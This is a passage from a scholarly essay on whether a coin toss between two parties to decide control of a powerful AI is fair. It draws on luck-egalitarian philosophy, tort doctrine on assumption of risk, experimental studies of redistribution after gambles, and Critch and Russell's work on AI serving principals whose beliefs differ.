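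Even someone who accepts it should hesitate to apply it to North. The carrot farmer's choice produced the extra carrots, but the gain from the draw comes from the decision to hold it, which South made as much as North did. The draw also doesn't produce a better AI than the compromise would. It gives one party all the control instead of dividing it, and this raises average utility only because both parties value divided control so little. The draw is zero-sum if one counts control instead of utility.

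Appealing to the gain also has a more general problem. Elford (2018), in *When Is Inequality Fair?*, argues that a reason to allow an inequality does not always make it fair. If admiring a tyrant would save many innocent people, that would be a good reason to admire him, but it would not make him admirable. Similarly, the higher average is a good reason for North and South to hold the draw, and perhaps to let its result stand, but it does not explain why North should be the one with 100.

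### Williams's defence of Dworkin

Williams (2013), in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice*, disputes Cohen's argument more directly than Butt, who accepts that the coin toss may leave an unfair result. Williams defends Dworkin's view that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, and not merely legitimate. As Elford describes the objection, there is no reason at all to correct the inequality, because of the choices made by the people who end up worse off.

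In *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*, David Miller credits Williams with the further point that a theory of equal shares is incomplete until it specifies what people may do with their shares. One can use this to defend the coin toss. If A and B are each entitled to $100,000 and to bet with it, and they do so without cheating, then the result comes from just shares used in permitted ways, and no step in the process was unjust.

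Williams also compares the argument with Cohen's earlier work. In 1989, Cohen wrote that egalitarians aim to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, for which the sufferer cannot be held responsible. The losing gambler chose to bet, so by that formula the loss may not be unjust. But in 2006 he described egalitarians as opposing inequalities between people who do not differ appropriately in responsibility. A and B are equally responsible for the bet, so by this formula the inequality between them is unfair. In most cases, one person has made a choice that left them worse off and another has not, and the two formulas lead to the same conclusion. They lead to different conclusions when both people have made the same choice, as North and South did.

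A defender of Dworkin might prefer the 1989 formula and say that the original and new shares are both fair because nobody suffered an unchosen disadvantage. Elford thinks this is the right standard but an inadequate reply, because it assumes what Cohen denies. Cohen accepted that choice removes the loser's grievance, but he asked why it should also make the inequality fair. The defender could add that taking money from the winner would introduce a new inequality in brute luck, but that is an objection only if the inequality in option luck was acceptable to begin with.

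Elford also notices that Cohen and Williams could both be partly right. On Elford's reading, Cohen claims that the inequality makes the state of affairs worse, which does not imply that anybody has a reason to correct it. So Cohen might be right that the result is unfair even if Williams is right that nobody has such a reason. But if the unfairness gives nobody a reason to act, it matters very little, and in practice they disagree only if it can give someone a reason to act.

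Suppose a stranger leaves $10,000 to either A or B, and a trustee chooses which. Many people would probably want the trustee to favour the loser. Cohen can say that favouring the loser reduces an unfair inequality. Williams can say that the money will do more good for someone with $50,000 than for someone with $150,000. To decide between these explanations, suppose instead that both gamblers are so rich that another $10,000 would make no difference to either life. If the trustee should still favour the loser, that supports Cohen, but it is not obvious that the trustee should.

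Williams's defence can help North if the parties started as equals and the compromise was really available. Even then, North and South staked their entire shares of control, whereas A and B each kept $50,000. The right to bet half of one's savings is a familiar part of owning money, but it is less clear that a fair share in a powerful AI includes the right to stake that whole share permanently on one toss. A theory of what people may do with their shares could reasonably exclude this, and Williams's general point would then not support North.

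### What the winner has reason to do

If Williams is right and his defence covers the draw, North commits no injustice by keeping everything, and sharing would be generous. If Cohen is right, North may also keep everything, but the result remains unfair. Albertsen, in *The Luck Egalitarianism of G.A. Cohen*, quotes Cohen's explanation that calling something an injustice means that the world is "less than fully just" while that thing exists, not that the state ought to rectify it. Cohen's position is therefore much milder than that of egalitarians who would equalise the effects of all luck.

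This unfairness gives North a reason to share only if people have some reason to reduce unfairness when they can. That is easy to accept, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice. A chess player may win a match because the opponent's train was late. The win is valid under the rules, and the opponent has no right to a replay, but the winner still has a good reason to offer one. North could similarly offer South a limited say over the AI, or a turn at directing it later. South would have no right to either, so its second complaint, that the result still stands, would fail even though North had a reason to change the result.

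Cohen suggested that the state might have a stronger case for taxing gambling winnings than for taxing some other kinds of income, and that the winner might have less right to leave them to heirs than money earned by work. Butt replies that one could accept this for bets in which people win each other's money but not for risks that create wealth. In the draw, whatever control one side gains, the other loses, so Cohen's suggestion could still apply. North might then be entitled to direct the AI but have a weaker claim to choose who directs it next. If the agreement expressly let North choose a successor, South would have no grievance about that either, but North would still have a reason to consult South.

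If North can help only one party, it may have less reason to help South than to help someone who did not gamble. Elford discusses an example of Zofia Stemplowska's in which two men, Adam and Ben, lose their homes in separate fires. A faulty cooker caused Adam's fire, and Ben caused his own by leaving a candle burning near the curtains. If only one spare flat is available, it seems Adam should get it. By the same reasoning, North should help East before South if both are in equal need, since East did nothing to cause its loss.

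Cohen also had a reason for limiting gambles whether or not their results are fair. In *Why Not Socialism?*, which Miller quotes, he worried that large inequalities from option luck could prevent people from living together in full community. He thought a society should forbid some of these inequalities for the sake of community, though he did not know whether forbidding them would contradict justice. North and South will still have to deal with each other after the coin toss, and they could not have an equal relationship if one side's complete control of the AI ruled it out. That possibility gives them a reason to limit the prize beforehand, even if Williams is right that the result would be just.

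## What a person gives up by accepting a risk

Cohen held that someone who loses a voluntary gamble has no just grievance, because they agreed to the gamble. But what people give up by agreeing depends on what they meant. A climber who hires a guide accepts that the mountain may kill her, but she has not agreed to die, promised to finish the climb, or told the guide that her family will never sue him.

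### Four acts of agreement

"Agreeing to the draw" could refer to any of four acts. Each one answers a different complaint.

| What South does | How South might put it | The complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Permits the risk | "You may toss a coin with my share at stake." | That the draw was held |
| Promises to abide by the result | "If I lose, I will leave you in control." | That the result stands |
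| Consents to a bad outcome | "If you win, you may close my hospitals." | How North uses control, for that use only |
| Waives a remedy | "Whatever happens, I will ask you for nothing." | That North refuses to help |

Permitting a risk does not settle who bears the loss if things go badly. A woman who lets her neighbour's son practise archery in her garden cannot complain that he shot arrows there, but if one goes through her greenhouse, she may reasonably expect somebody to pay for the glass. Likewise, if South lets North put South's share of the AI at stake, South gives up only the complaint that the draw took place.

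South gives up its complaint about the result only if it promises to abide by that result as well as permitting the draw. Friends who toss a coin for a ticket usually do both at once, so the difference is rarely noticeable. But two colleagues might toss a coin, out of curiosity, over which of them should take a job abroad, without either promising to go. The draw for the AI gives the winner control from then on, so a party that enters it on those terms also promises to abide by the result.

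Gamblers seldom consent to the bad outcome itself. Unlike a patient who agrees to have a leg amputated, a patient who accepts a 1 percent risk of losing a leg consents only to the risk. South likewise accepted a risk of ending up with 0 without consenting to everything North might do after winning.

Someone who waives a remedy may still be wronged, but can no longer demand that anyone put the wrong right. Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, notes that a member of a health club can sign away the right to sue over the club's carelessness without knowing about the particular danger that later injures her. A waiver can therefore cover more than the acceptance of a risk, which in the traditional American doctrine extends only to dangers the person knew about. But courts are less willing to enforce waivers that cover medical care, or harm inflicted recklessly or on purpose. If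 morality has similar limits, even a sweeping waiver by South would not excuse a deliberate attack on its hospitals. The waiver could more plausibly remove South's claim to help after an ordinary loss, provided South had clearly said that it would not ask for any.

### When the law treats a risk as accepted

Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, has long had to separate these acts. A defendant who successfully invokes the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, "no wrong is done to the willing", pays nothing, even for an injury he carelessly caused. American lawyers usually call this assumption of risk. Their standard example is a 1929 New York case about the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made its riders fall. A man who had watched others tumble stepped on, fell and broke his kneecap, and the court refused him damages.

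A person can know about a risk without accepting it. William Prosser, who wrote a leading American textbook on torts, described a pedestrian who walks carelessly into a stream of speeding cars. The pedestrian sees the danger but does not agree that the drivers may stop looking out for people. In the passage that Simons quotes, Prosser says that the pedestrian is insisting that they take care. Similarly, South may have known that North could be ruthless, and East may have known every detail of the draw, but neither accepted North's later conduct just by knowing that it was possible.

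The law also distinguishes consent to a contact from assumption of a risk. A wrestler consents to holds and throws that are certain to happen, while a passenger who gets into a car with a reckless driver accepts only a chance of a crash. Simons thinks the two are more alike than they look, because even the wrestler does not consent to a broken wrist. He describes two friends, Alice and Betty, who take turns jumping from a low branch into each other's arms. If the game injures Betty, she gets no damages, because the law treats her consent to the catch as enough even though she did not agree to the injury.

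The handover of control to North is like the catch, because South agreed to it if North won. The hardships that ordinarily follow from having no say over the AI are like Betty's injury. On this model, South cannot complain that North caused these hardships, even though South never separately consented to them.

In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man went flying with a friend who he knew was drunk. The passenger drove them to the airfield and helped to start and refuel the light aircraft. It crashed soon after take-off, killing the pilot, who had drunk the equivalent of seventeen whiskies, and severely injuring the passenger. The passenger sued for negligence and won at trial, but lost in the English Court of Appeal. The judges found that the danger was obvious and great, and that he was sober enough to understand it. Lord Justice Fox concluded that by embarking on the flight he "had implicitly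 waived his rights".

This treats permission and waiver as a single act. The passenger plainly accepted the risk of flying with a drunken pilot, but he may never have thought about whether he could sue. In *Assumption of Risk, After All*, Dorfman (2014) objects more generally that agreeing to face a risk is not the same as releasing the person who creates it from liability. Simons also distrusts waivers that courts infer from conduct. He argues that if courts want to deny compensation to people who choose danger, they should defend that policy openly instead of pretending that the parties made a contract.

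Dorfman nevertheless defends the doctrine, arguing that it depends on a choice a person can make alone and so needs no contract. A person who assumes a risk in effect becomes its owner, and any harm that results is not a wrong. This would explain why the passenger in *Morris v Murray* had no claim even if he waived nothing. The crash was the danger he had chosen, and the pilot made no further decision to bring it about. South's loss of the toss is similar, but an attack on South's hospitals would be different because it would come from a new decision by North.

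North could answer with another of Dorfman's examples, in which a citizen votes for a talented but unreliable politician who then introduces an immigration policy she finds unjust. Dorfman thinks she cannot complain, although the policy was the politician's own later decision. This view is plausible if the policy merely offends her. But if the politician used the office to seize her house, her vote would hardly excuse it.

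Timing is also a difficulty. In 1939 an English court doubted that anyone could accept another person's carelessness before it happened, because nobody can know the full extent of the danger at that point. The judges in *Morris v Murray* distinguished that case, and the passenger in *Morris* could at least see how drunk the pilot was. South had to agree before North had decided what to do with the AI, so South knew much less about what it was accepting.

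### Whether consent needs its own rule

Many lawyers would abolish assumption of risk. Gardner argues in *Rethinking Risk-Taking* that volenti rests on unjustified ideas about people agreeing to risks and leads to harmful outcomes. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law guide many courts, rejected assumption of risk as a separate defence in 2000. Stephen Sugarman, whom Simons discusses, urges lawyers tempted to use the phrase to "say something else", such as that the injured person signed a valid release, that the defendant had no duty or had met it, or that the injured person was also careless and should bear part of the loss.

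Under a strict version of assumption of risk, the old rule, a person who knows of a danger and chooses to face it recovers nothing. Rescue cases show what is wrong with this. Suppose a landlord negligently lets a flat become a fire hazard, and a tenant comes home to find it burning with his child inside. He runs in to save the child and is burned. The strict rule gives him nothing, because he knew the danger and chose to face it. If the court asks instead whether he acted reasonably, he can recover in full.

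The old rule also sometimes seems unnecessary. In 1950 the High Court of Australia considered the claim of a passenger who was hurt in a car crash after spending hours drinking with the driver. The trial judge had found that the driver breached no duty to the passenger, while two of the High Court judges held that the passenger had accepted the risk, and either reason was enough to defeat the claim.

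Simons replies that consent matters in its own right. If a man dares a friend to punch him hard in the stomach and the punch injures him, a court awards him nothing because he agreed to the punch, whether or not the dare was sensible. It would be odd if agreement barred a claim against someone who acted on purpose but not against someone who was merely careless.

The draw supports Simons on this point. South chose reasonably when it preferred the draw to the compromise. If only reasonableness mattered, as it does for the rescuer, a sensible gambler would have a better claim to compensation than a foolish one, which is a strange way to treat a bet. The critics could avoid this result by saying that North had no duty to refrain from a fair draw with a willing partner, but this still depends on South's willingness.

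Rules about duty have practical advantages when an activity involves many people. A baseball club cannot find out whether each of its thousands of spectators knows that balls fly into the stands. Under a general rule, even a newcomer unaware of the danger gets no compensation, and the club can predict what it will have to pay for. But the draw happens once, between parties that can question each other beforehand, so there is little reason to ask what a typical party would have understood instead of what South understood.

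Simons would keep at most part of the old doctrine. Courts that applied it compared two options, staying away or facing the danger, and held that people who chose the danger had accepted it. Simons adds a third option, the same activity without the undue danger, which the defendant should have provided. If a rink prepares its ice badly, a skater who notices and carries on prefers slippery ice to going home, but he would have liked good ice best. Simons thinks such a skater should not automatically lose his claim. But a rider who sees the Flopper running at twice its proper speed and steps on because it looks like more fun "fully prefers" the risk, and so has no claim. Even so, Simons considers it a close question whether courts should adopt this narrower defence, partly because it is hard to prove what somebody would have chosen.

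By this test, South fully preferred the draw if the compromise was on offer, since it turned down the safer way of sharing the AI. But South would surely have liked the draw better if the rules had barred the winner from attacking the loser's hospitals, unless it hoped to attack North's hospitals itself. So South did not fully prefer the danger of an attack, even if it knew of the danger.

Simons would also deny compensation to some people who insist on an arrangement the other party was free to refuse, such as a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift. Similarly, if North had been content with the compromise and South had talked it into the draw for South's own benefit, South could hardly blame North for holding it.

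### How far the acceptance reaches

A boxer accepts punches, including one that breaks his nose, but not a blow from an iron bar, even if the bar would do less damage. Under the American rule that Simons cites, consent covers the conduct a person agreed to and "substantially the same conduct". A blow slightly harder than the person expected is usually within the consent, but a much harder one is not.

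South clearly accepted the risk of some harmful uses of the AI. Suppose North has the AI design new industries that drive South's exporters out of business. South agreed that the AI might give South's aims no weight, and losing customers to a better competitor is an ordinary consequence of that. Ruining South's harvests or seizing its territory would be different, because the draw settled only who directs the AI, and these acts would wrong South if North carried them out with its own army.

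One can disregard people's aims without disregarding their rights, so North would be wrong to reply that an AI that gives South's aims no weight may remove anything of South's that gets in its way. A developer who buys the last field in a village may build on it without considering what the neighbours had hoped to do there, but he may not burn down the house next door.

North could close South's hospitals in two ways. If the hospitals run on the shared AI, North might assign the AI to other work. South accepted something very close to this when it agreed that the loser would have no say over what the AI does. North might instead have the AI break into the hospitals' own computers and disable them. That is clearly outside the agreement, because South would lose something it never staked. Even the reassignment could wrong South if North made it without warning while patients were in surgery,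 when it could have waited a week with almost no loss to itself.

If losing the draw had also meant sabotage that brought South down to −50, the draw would have been worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25 to South, less than the compromise (40) and even less than the race (30). If losing had meant −20, the draw would have been worth exactly 40, the same as the compromise. With the compromise available, South would have refused any draw in which losing meant less than −20, so North cannot plausibly say that South accepted one.

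This check can only rule out acceptance. South would still have entered the lottery if it had expected a loss to leave it at −10, but that does not mean it agreed to the extra harm. Similarly, a boxer who would have fought for half the purse has not agreed to give half of it back.

Careless harm is harder to classify. Suppose the AI miscalculates while building a dam for North, and the flood destroys South's crops. Many American courts let people who play sports together sue each other only for reckless or intentional injuries, so that fear of lawsuits does not discourage them from playing. North could ask for similar latitude, since nobody can run a powerful system without mistakes. But players also benefit from that rule and can leave the game, while South gets nothing from North's dam and cannot leave. South has a good case for compensation unless it knew that North was likely to be careless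 in this way, as the passenger knew about the drunken pilot.

The parties can also agree on new limits after they have started. Simons describes friends playing touch football who agree to hit less hard after one of them, Paul, complains. If another player, Quinn, keeps playing roughly and injures Paul, Paul may be able to recover damages. But a third player, Roger, who also ignored the new limit, should get nothing if Quinn injures him. Similarly, if North promised after the draw to leave South's power stations alone, South could hold North to that promise, but South's complaint would be weaker if South had kept sabotaging North's.

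### Changing one's mind

In *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Fuller (1949) imagines five men trapped in a cave by a landslide. Doctors tell them by radio that they will probably starve before rescuers can reach them, but could survive by eating one of the group. Roger Whetmore proposes throwing dice to choose the victim. The others are reluctant but eventually agree. Before the throw, Whetmore withdraws, saying he would rather wait another week. The others accuse him of "a breach of faith", and one of them throws the dice for him. They ask whether he objects to the fairness of the throw, and he says he does not. He loses, and they kill and eat him. After the rescue, a court convicts the four survivors of murder, and they appeal.

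Justice Foster, one of Fuller's fictional judges, would acquit the defendants. He argues that the men were beyond the reach of ordinary law and had to draw up a "new charter of government", which Whetmore proposed and they all accepted. Justice Tatting objects that Foster says nothing about Whetmore's withdrawal. If the agreement justified the killing, it must have been irrevocable, and the others must have been entitled to enforce it by violence. Whetmore would then have had no right of self-defence, and if he had shot his attackers with a hidden revolver, he would have been the murderer under Foster's reasoning. The judges divide evenly, so the convictions stand.

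When asked, Whetmore accepted that the throw was fair, but this does not show that he rejoined the lottery. A man who expects the others to throw for him no matter what he says has good reason to check that the throw is fair, and he can do that without agreeing to be bound by the result.

Whether Whetmore was free to withdraw depends on whether he had given permission or made a promise. People can usually withdraw permission whenever they like. A patient, for example, can call off an operation just before it starts without acting in bad faith. But a promise still binds people who change their minds, so if Whetmore had promised to go through with the plan, the others had some reason to feel betrayed. Even so, a person who breaks a promise normally owes an apology or compensation. It does not follow that the others may force the promised act on him, especially when that means killing him, since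 some rights may be impossible to give up.

Justice Handy, who has little patience with legal puzzles, says he is disappointed that nobody asked whether Whetmore had merely revoked an offer before anyone acted on it. That question matters for the draw because if South proposes one, South can withdraw the proposal without owing anything while North is still considering it. Whetmore's companions had already accepted his plan, so he could not so easily claim that he was only withdrawing an offer.

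Once North has accepted, South can still withdraw before the toss, but North then has a complaint. North expected 50 from the draw, so it loses 10 if the parties fall back on the compromise and 20 if they race. It can fairly ask for compensation, such as better terms in the compromise. It has a much weaker case for tossing the coin anyway and taking South's share of the AI by force if it wins. Holding South to the draw would be less terrible than holding Whetmore to the dice, since nobody would die, but a total loss is still grave enough that compensation seems the better remedy.

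South has a much weaker case for withdrawing after the toss. Whetmore withdrew before he knew how the dice would fall, whereas South would be withdrawing because it had lost. If losers could do this, winning a draw would gain nothing, and North staked its own share only because South had promised to abide by the result. South therefore cannot undo the result by changing its mind.

South may still be able to withdraw particular permissions. A boxer who gives up in the third round loses the fight, but his opponent must stop punching him. If South had allowed the winner to test new machines on its land, it could end the tests without asking for control of the AI, unless it had promised to let them continue.

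North's reliance on the agreement can limit South's freedom to withdraw even before the toss. Simons writes that it would be unfair to let someone recover damages from a defendant who justifiably relied on that person's apparent consent. Suppose North trusts the agreement and dismantles the laboratory it would need for a race, so that its chance of winning one falls from a half to a tenth. The race is now worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to South, more than the 50 it expects from the draw, and only 0.1 × 60 = 6 to North. South could profit by withdrawing, but only because North trusted it. South should either go ahead with the draw or first restore North's position, for example by paying to rebuild the laboratory.

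Third parties may rely on the agreement too. East might move its hospitals onto the shared AI because it expects the dispute to be over by a certain date. If South knows this, it owes East a warning before it withdraws, and perhaps some help with the cost of moving back. But East's plans do not oblige South to stake its whole share on a coin toss. Reliance also creates such duties only when it is reasonable. If South had said at the start that it might withdraw, North would have dismantled its laboratory at its own risk.

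## How people judge those who gambled and lost

The agreement will keep the peace only if people respect it after the draw, whatever South gave up by agreeing to it. South's citizens would have to live with an AI that ignores their aims, and other countries would have to decide whether to take South's side. Economists have run experiments on how people treat gamblers who lose. The results give some idea of whether people would accept the outcome of an agreed draw, but they cannot settle whether the loser has a complaint. Everyone in a village, including the widow herself, may think it right that she loses her husband's land to his brothers, but it could still be unjust.

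### Fair beforehand, then fair afterwards

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, asked students in San Diego to divide lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already allocated ten of the twenty tickets, for example eight to one family and two to the other, and the student allocated the rest. Most students evened out the chances, in this example by giving two tickets to the first family and eight to the second. If the winning ticket was among the student's own ten, the experimenters said so, without revealing which ticket it was, and let the student divide those ten again. Many students then gave five to each family.

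In the main experiments, 239 students made 478 such pairs of choices. In 44.3 percent of the pairs, the student first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to an equal split of the remaining tickets. The student equalised the overall chances and then left the allocation unchanged in only 17.2 percent.

Switching to an equal split after the draw defeats the purpose of the student's first choice, which was to treat the families equally. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A, and the student gives the other ten to family B, so that each has a 50 percent chance. If the student always splits those ten equally when one of them wins, A's chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, three times B's.

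Andreoni and colleagues contrast this with a story from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and tosses a coin to be fair. Abby wins. Ben points out that if his mother preferred a coin toss to choosing a child herself, she should prefer another toss now. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance". North wants everyone to judge the draw as this mother does, but most of the students judged differently.

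The switch has two possible explanations. The students may care about the families' overall chances when they first choose and about the remaining chances later. They would then be inconsistent over time, and those who foresee this should want to commit themselves to their first choice. Or the students may be following a simple rule, such as "treat the families equally in whatever decision is in front of you". Someone who follows that rule cares about more than consequences, sees no conflict between the two choices and wants to stay free to make the second.

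To test the first explanation, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 students choose, before they knew whose ticket had won, to give up the chance to revise. The students asked to be bound 40.6 percent of the time and to stay free 30.2 percent of the time, and otherwise did not mind. Revisions fell from 65.3 percent of choices to 36.8 percent. This drop may not support the first explanation, because the students keenest to be bound were those who had never revised anything. They asked to be bound more than 65 percent of the time, and may only have wanted to avoid entering the same answer twice. Students who had switched at every opportunity asked to be bound only 17 percent of the time, and to stay free more than half the time.

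Another 46 students had to write instructions in advance for what to do if one of their tickets won. Of these, 57 percent called for an equal split of the ten tickets, and only 16 percent kept the overall chances even. A student who cared only about the overall chances would have had no reason to plan a switch. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the simple rule is the most common explanation, although some students were probably inconsistent.

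So even if South's citizens support the draw beforehand, they may still demand a share of control after losing it, and they may sincerely believe that the same principle supports both. The parties could find this out early by asking their citizens, "If we lose, should the winner keep everything?" The answers might be informative, because the students' advance instructions were very similar to the choices that others made once they knew one of their tickets had won.

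But the Kenyan families, unlike South, had not chosen to gamble, and the students redivided the tickets before any family had won. Anyone who proposes sharing after the toss is asking a known winner to give something up.

### Sharing between people who chose the risk

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) ran what they believe was the first experiment on fairness and risk-taking. Many participants considered only whether the gamblers had had equal opportunities, and did not redistribute the winnings. But most favoured some redistribution after the gamble, and many distinguished inequalities between people who had made the same choice from inequalities between people who had made different choices. Both the gamblers and impartial spectators showed these patterns. The gamblers' views are especially relevant to the draw, although a loser who favours sharing may only want the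 money. A winner who favours sharing is better evidence of what gamblers think is fair, because the winner would have to pay.

Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, built on this design. People recruited online chose between 100 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid 300 or nothing. Then 353 students in Cologne, acting as spectators, looked at pairs of these people and could move tokens from one to the other. The spectators fell into four main types when grouped statistically by their decisions.

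| Type of spectator | Number | Two gamblers, with 300 and 0 | Losing gambler with 0, cautious person with 100 | Winning gambler with 300, cautious person with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 80 | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Egalitarian | 64 | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Choice egalitarian | 101 | Shares | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Insurer | 79 | Shares | Shares | Leaves it |

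The other 29 spectators followed no clear pattern. North and South are like the two gamblers with 300 and 0, since both took the same risk and only one won. Only the libertarians would let that result stand. The other three types, 244 of the 353 spectators, would transfer some of the winnings to the loser. Choice egalitarians, the largest group, reason much as Butt does when he treats people who ran the same risk as one cohort. They would have North share with South but would take nothing from North for a cautious owner who had declined the draw.

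On gambles between equals, most of these spectators seem closer to Cohen, who thought the result unfair, than to Dworkin. But Cohen also thought that the loser has no just grievance, and the experiment does not test whether spectators agree, since they could give the loser half the tokens and still think the loser had no right to them. Sharing also cost the spectators nothing, because they earned the same fixed payment whatever they decided.

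Bortolotti and colleagues also varied how the gamble ended. In the first version, chance decided. In the second, chance still decided, but the gamble also benefited a third person. In the third, that person decided whether to split 600 equally with the gambler or keep it all. The researchers measured inequality in each pair as the difference between the two payoffs divided by their sum, so 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything. Among pairs that started out unequal, inequality averaged 0.83 before the spectators acted. Afterwards it averaged 0.52 in the first version, 0.48 in the second and 0.41 in the third.

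Spectators helped losers more when another person could have let them down than when only chance was involved. Insurers, who compensate gamblers left with nothing, were the most common type in the third version, at 32 percent. A follow-up study found that uncertainty about how the third person would behave did not explain the difference. Bortolotti and colleagues think spectators were reacting to a breach of trust. The spectators could not take tokens from the person who had kept all 600, so any help for the loser came from the other gambler in the pair, who had not betrayed anyone.

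If people judge the draw in the same way, they will feel some sympathy for South because it lost, and more if North then turns the AI against South's hospitals. This fits the distinction between South's complaint about the result and its complaint about North's conduct.

People's judgements also depend on whether they trust the coin. In another experiment, Bortolotti, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Too Lucky to Be True*, had third parties redistribute income between a rich and a poor person. In one version the rich person had been lucky, and in two others the rich person might have cheated. Suspicion of cheating alone changed the third parties' views considerably and left them more divided. North therefore has a practical reason to let South inspect the coin, even if North is certain that it is fair. Otherwise North could lose much of its support over a rumour of cheating, while other people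 might defend North more firmly.

### Choices that changed nothing

People may also hold a choice against the loser even when that choice could not have made any difference. Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2018), in *Choice and personal responsibility*, started from two conditions in the philosophical literature. A person should not have to answer for an outcome if choosing differently would not have changed its likelihood, or if the only way to avoid it was unreasonably burdensome. Vallentyne's travellers in the storm meet the first condition because they face the same risk of lightning whether they stop or keep going.

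In a laboratory experiment, 422 Norwegian students spent half an hour unscrambling sentences. A lottery then paid each of them either 800 kroner or nothing, and each decided whether to move money from a winner to a loser. There were three versions:

- No choice: the lottery simply decided who got paid.
- A nominal choice: workers chose whether a yellow or a green ball would win, and the urn held equal numbers of both.
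- A forced choice: workers could enter the lottery or take a certain 25 kroner, one sixteenth of what the lottery paid on average.

When the workers had no choice, 63 percent of spectators split the money equally. The share fell to 42 percent after a nominal choice and 47 percent after a forced one. The researchers repeated the experiment with 5,757 spectators from the general Norwegian population. These spectators divided smaller sums between workers recruited online and judged some variations on the original three versions.

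| Version, with work beforehand | Spectators who split equally, students | Spectators who split equally, general population |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | 63% | 78% |
| Nominal choice | 42% | 61% |
| Forced choice | 47% | 58% |

The main result held up well in the larger sample. Among students, only right-wing spectators had clearly become more tolerant of inequality when the workers made a choice, but in the general population left-wing spectators did too. The effect persisted when the alternative to the lottery was receiving nothing, or even losing 25 cents, so no sensible worker would have declined to enter.

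About 82 percent of the online spectators said that workers had no control over their earnings, whether the workers had no choice or a nominal one. The effect of a nominal choice was much the same among these spectators, so a belief that workers had some power over the draw does not seem to explain it. The effect was also no weaker among people who did well on a test of careful reasoning. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that making any choice creates an impression of agency, and that people attach moral importance to the choice even when they know it changed nothing.

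If an outside power imposed the draw on North and South but let South call heads or tails, the call would give South no more control. Onlookers might still be more willing to leave it with nothing because it "chose heads". If the compromise were unavailable and South's only alternative were the race, many people would probably still hold South's agreement against it, whatever philosophers conclude about choices with no reasonable alternative. So even if most onlookers say that South brought the loss on itself, that is poor evidence that it had a real choice. But most spectators in the general population shared equally after a forced choice, so the effect would reduce South's support without eliminating it.

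A choice can also count against people in matters it did not affect. In *Luck, choice and responsibility*, Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen (2015) let spectators compensate people for two kinds of bad luck, only one of which people could control their exposure to. Some spectators equalised everything and some equalised nothing. Many others based their help for uncontrollable losses on what the person had chosen about the controllable risk, although the two were independent.

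South could suffer from this after an earthquake. Suppose it turned down mutual insurance against losing the draw, and later asked North to help rescue people from collapsed buildings. The insurance concerned only the draw, and refusing it did not make an earthquake more likely or waive any claim to be rescued from one. Some onlookers might still think South had forfeited North's help by refusing it.

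### From small prizes to control of an AI

None of these experiments involved a powerful AI, and the stakes were tiny by comparison. The Kenyan families stood to gain $10, and the online gamblers in the study by Bortolotti and colleagues earned about $2 on average. A Norwegian student who lost the lottery still received 100 kroner for turning up and could earn more the next day, whereas South would have no later chance to regain any control. People may be more eager to help someone who has lost so much. But the winner would also have to give up much more to share, and some people may think that too much to ask.

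The gamblers, who bet against an urn or a computer or trusted a stranger, had also never agreed to let the winner keep the money. North and South would have made that agreement. In a closer experiment, two people would sign a statement that the winner keeps everything, then toss a coin for a month's pay. Researchers would ask both of them and some spectators whether the winner should share. The promise would presumably make more people willing to let the result stand.

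Most of the people making these judgements had no stake in the result. Andreoni and colleagues ask whether people with a direct stake would move as freely between the two views of fairness or settle on whichever one served them. After the draw, North could easily persuade itself that only equal chances matter, and South could as easily persuade itself that only equal results do. Both views are appealing enough that neither side would need to feel dishonest.

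The experimenters also carried out whatever the spectators decided. Nobody could enforce a decision against North if it alone directed a powerful AI, so South might stay silent after the draw only because protest would be useless. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that concern for disaster victims may help explain why the United States relies so heavily on relief after disasters, which weakens the incentive to insure beforehand. South might likewise skip insurance because it expects the world to make North share, but this would be unwise, since the world might agree with South and still be unable to help.

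## Parties who agree because they hold different beliefs

North and South both know that a fair coin gives each of them an even chance. Many other gambles have no agreed odds, and people enter them because each side thinks it will probably win. The loser of such a gamble agreed to it, but only because of a belief that the winner did not share. It is less obvious that this kind of agreement makes the gamble a good idea or leaves the loser without a complaint.

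### An AI that settles bets

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how an AI should act for two parties, or "principals", who want different things and have different beliefs about what will happen. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals have the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

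Critch and Russell proved that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. To be Pareto-optimal, the AI must always choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

w₁ and w₂ are the principals' starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed. E₁ is the utility that the first principal would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second principal. In effect, the AI multiplies each principal's weight by how well that principal predicted the AI's observations. If both principals have the same beliefs, P₁ equals P₂ and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

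In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Sharing gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

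The formula produces the bet. If the starting weights are 0.5 each and the cake is red, giving it all to Alice scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5. Sharing it scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5. A robot with fixed weights of 0.5 would share the cake whatever its colour. Critch and Russell proved that no fixed weights could give both Alice and Bob an expected 27.

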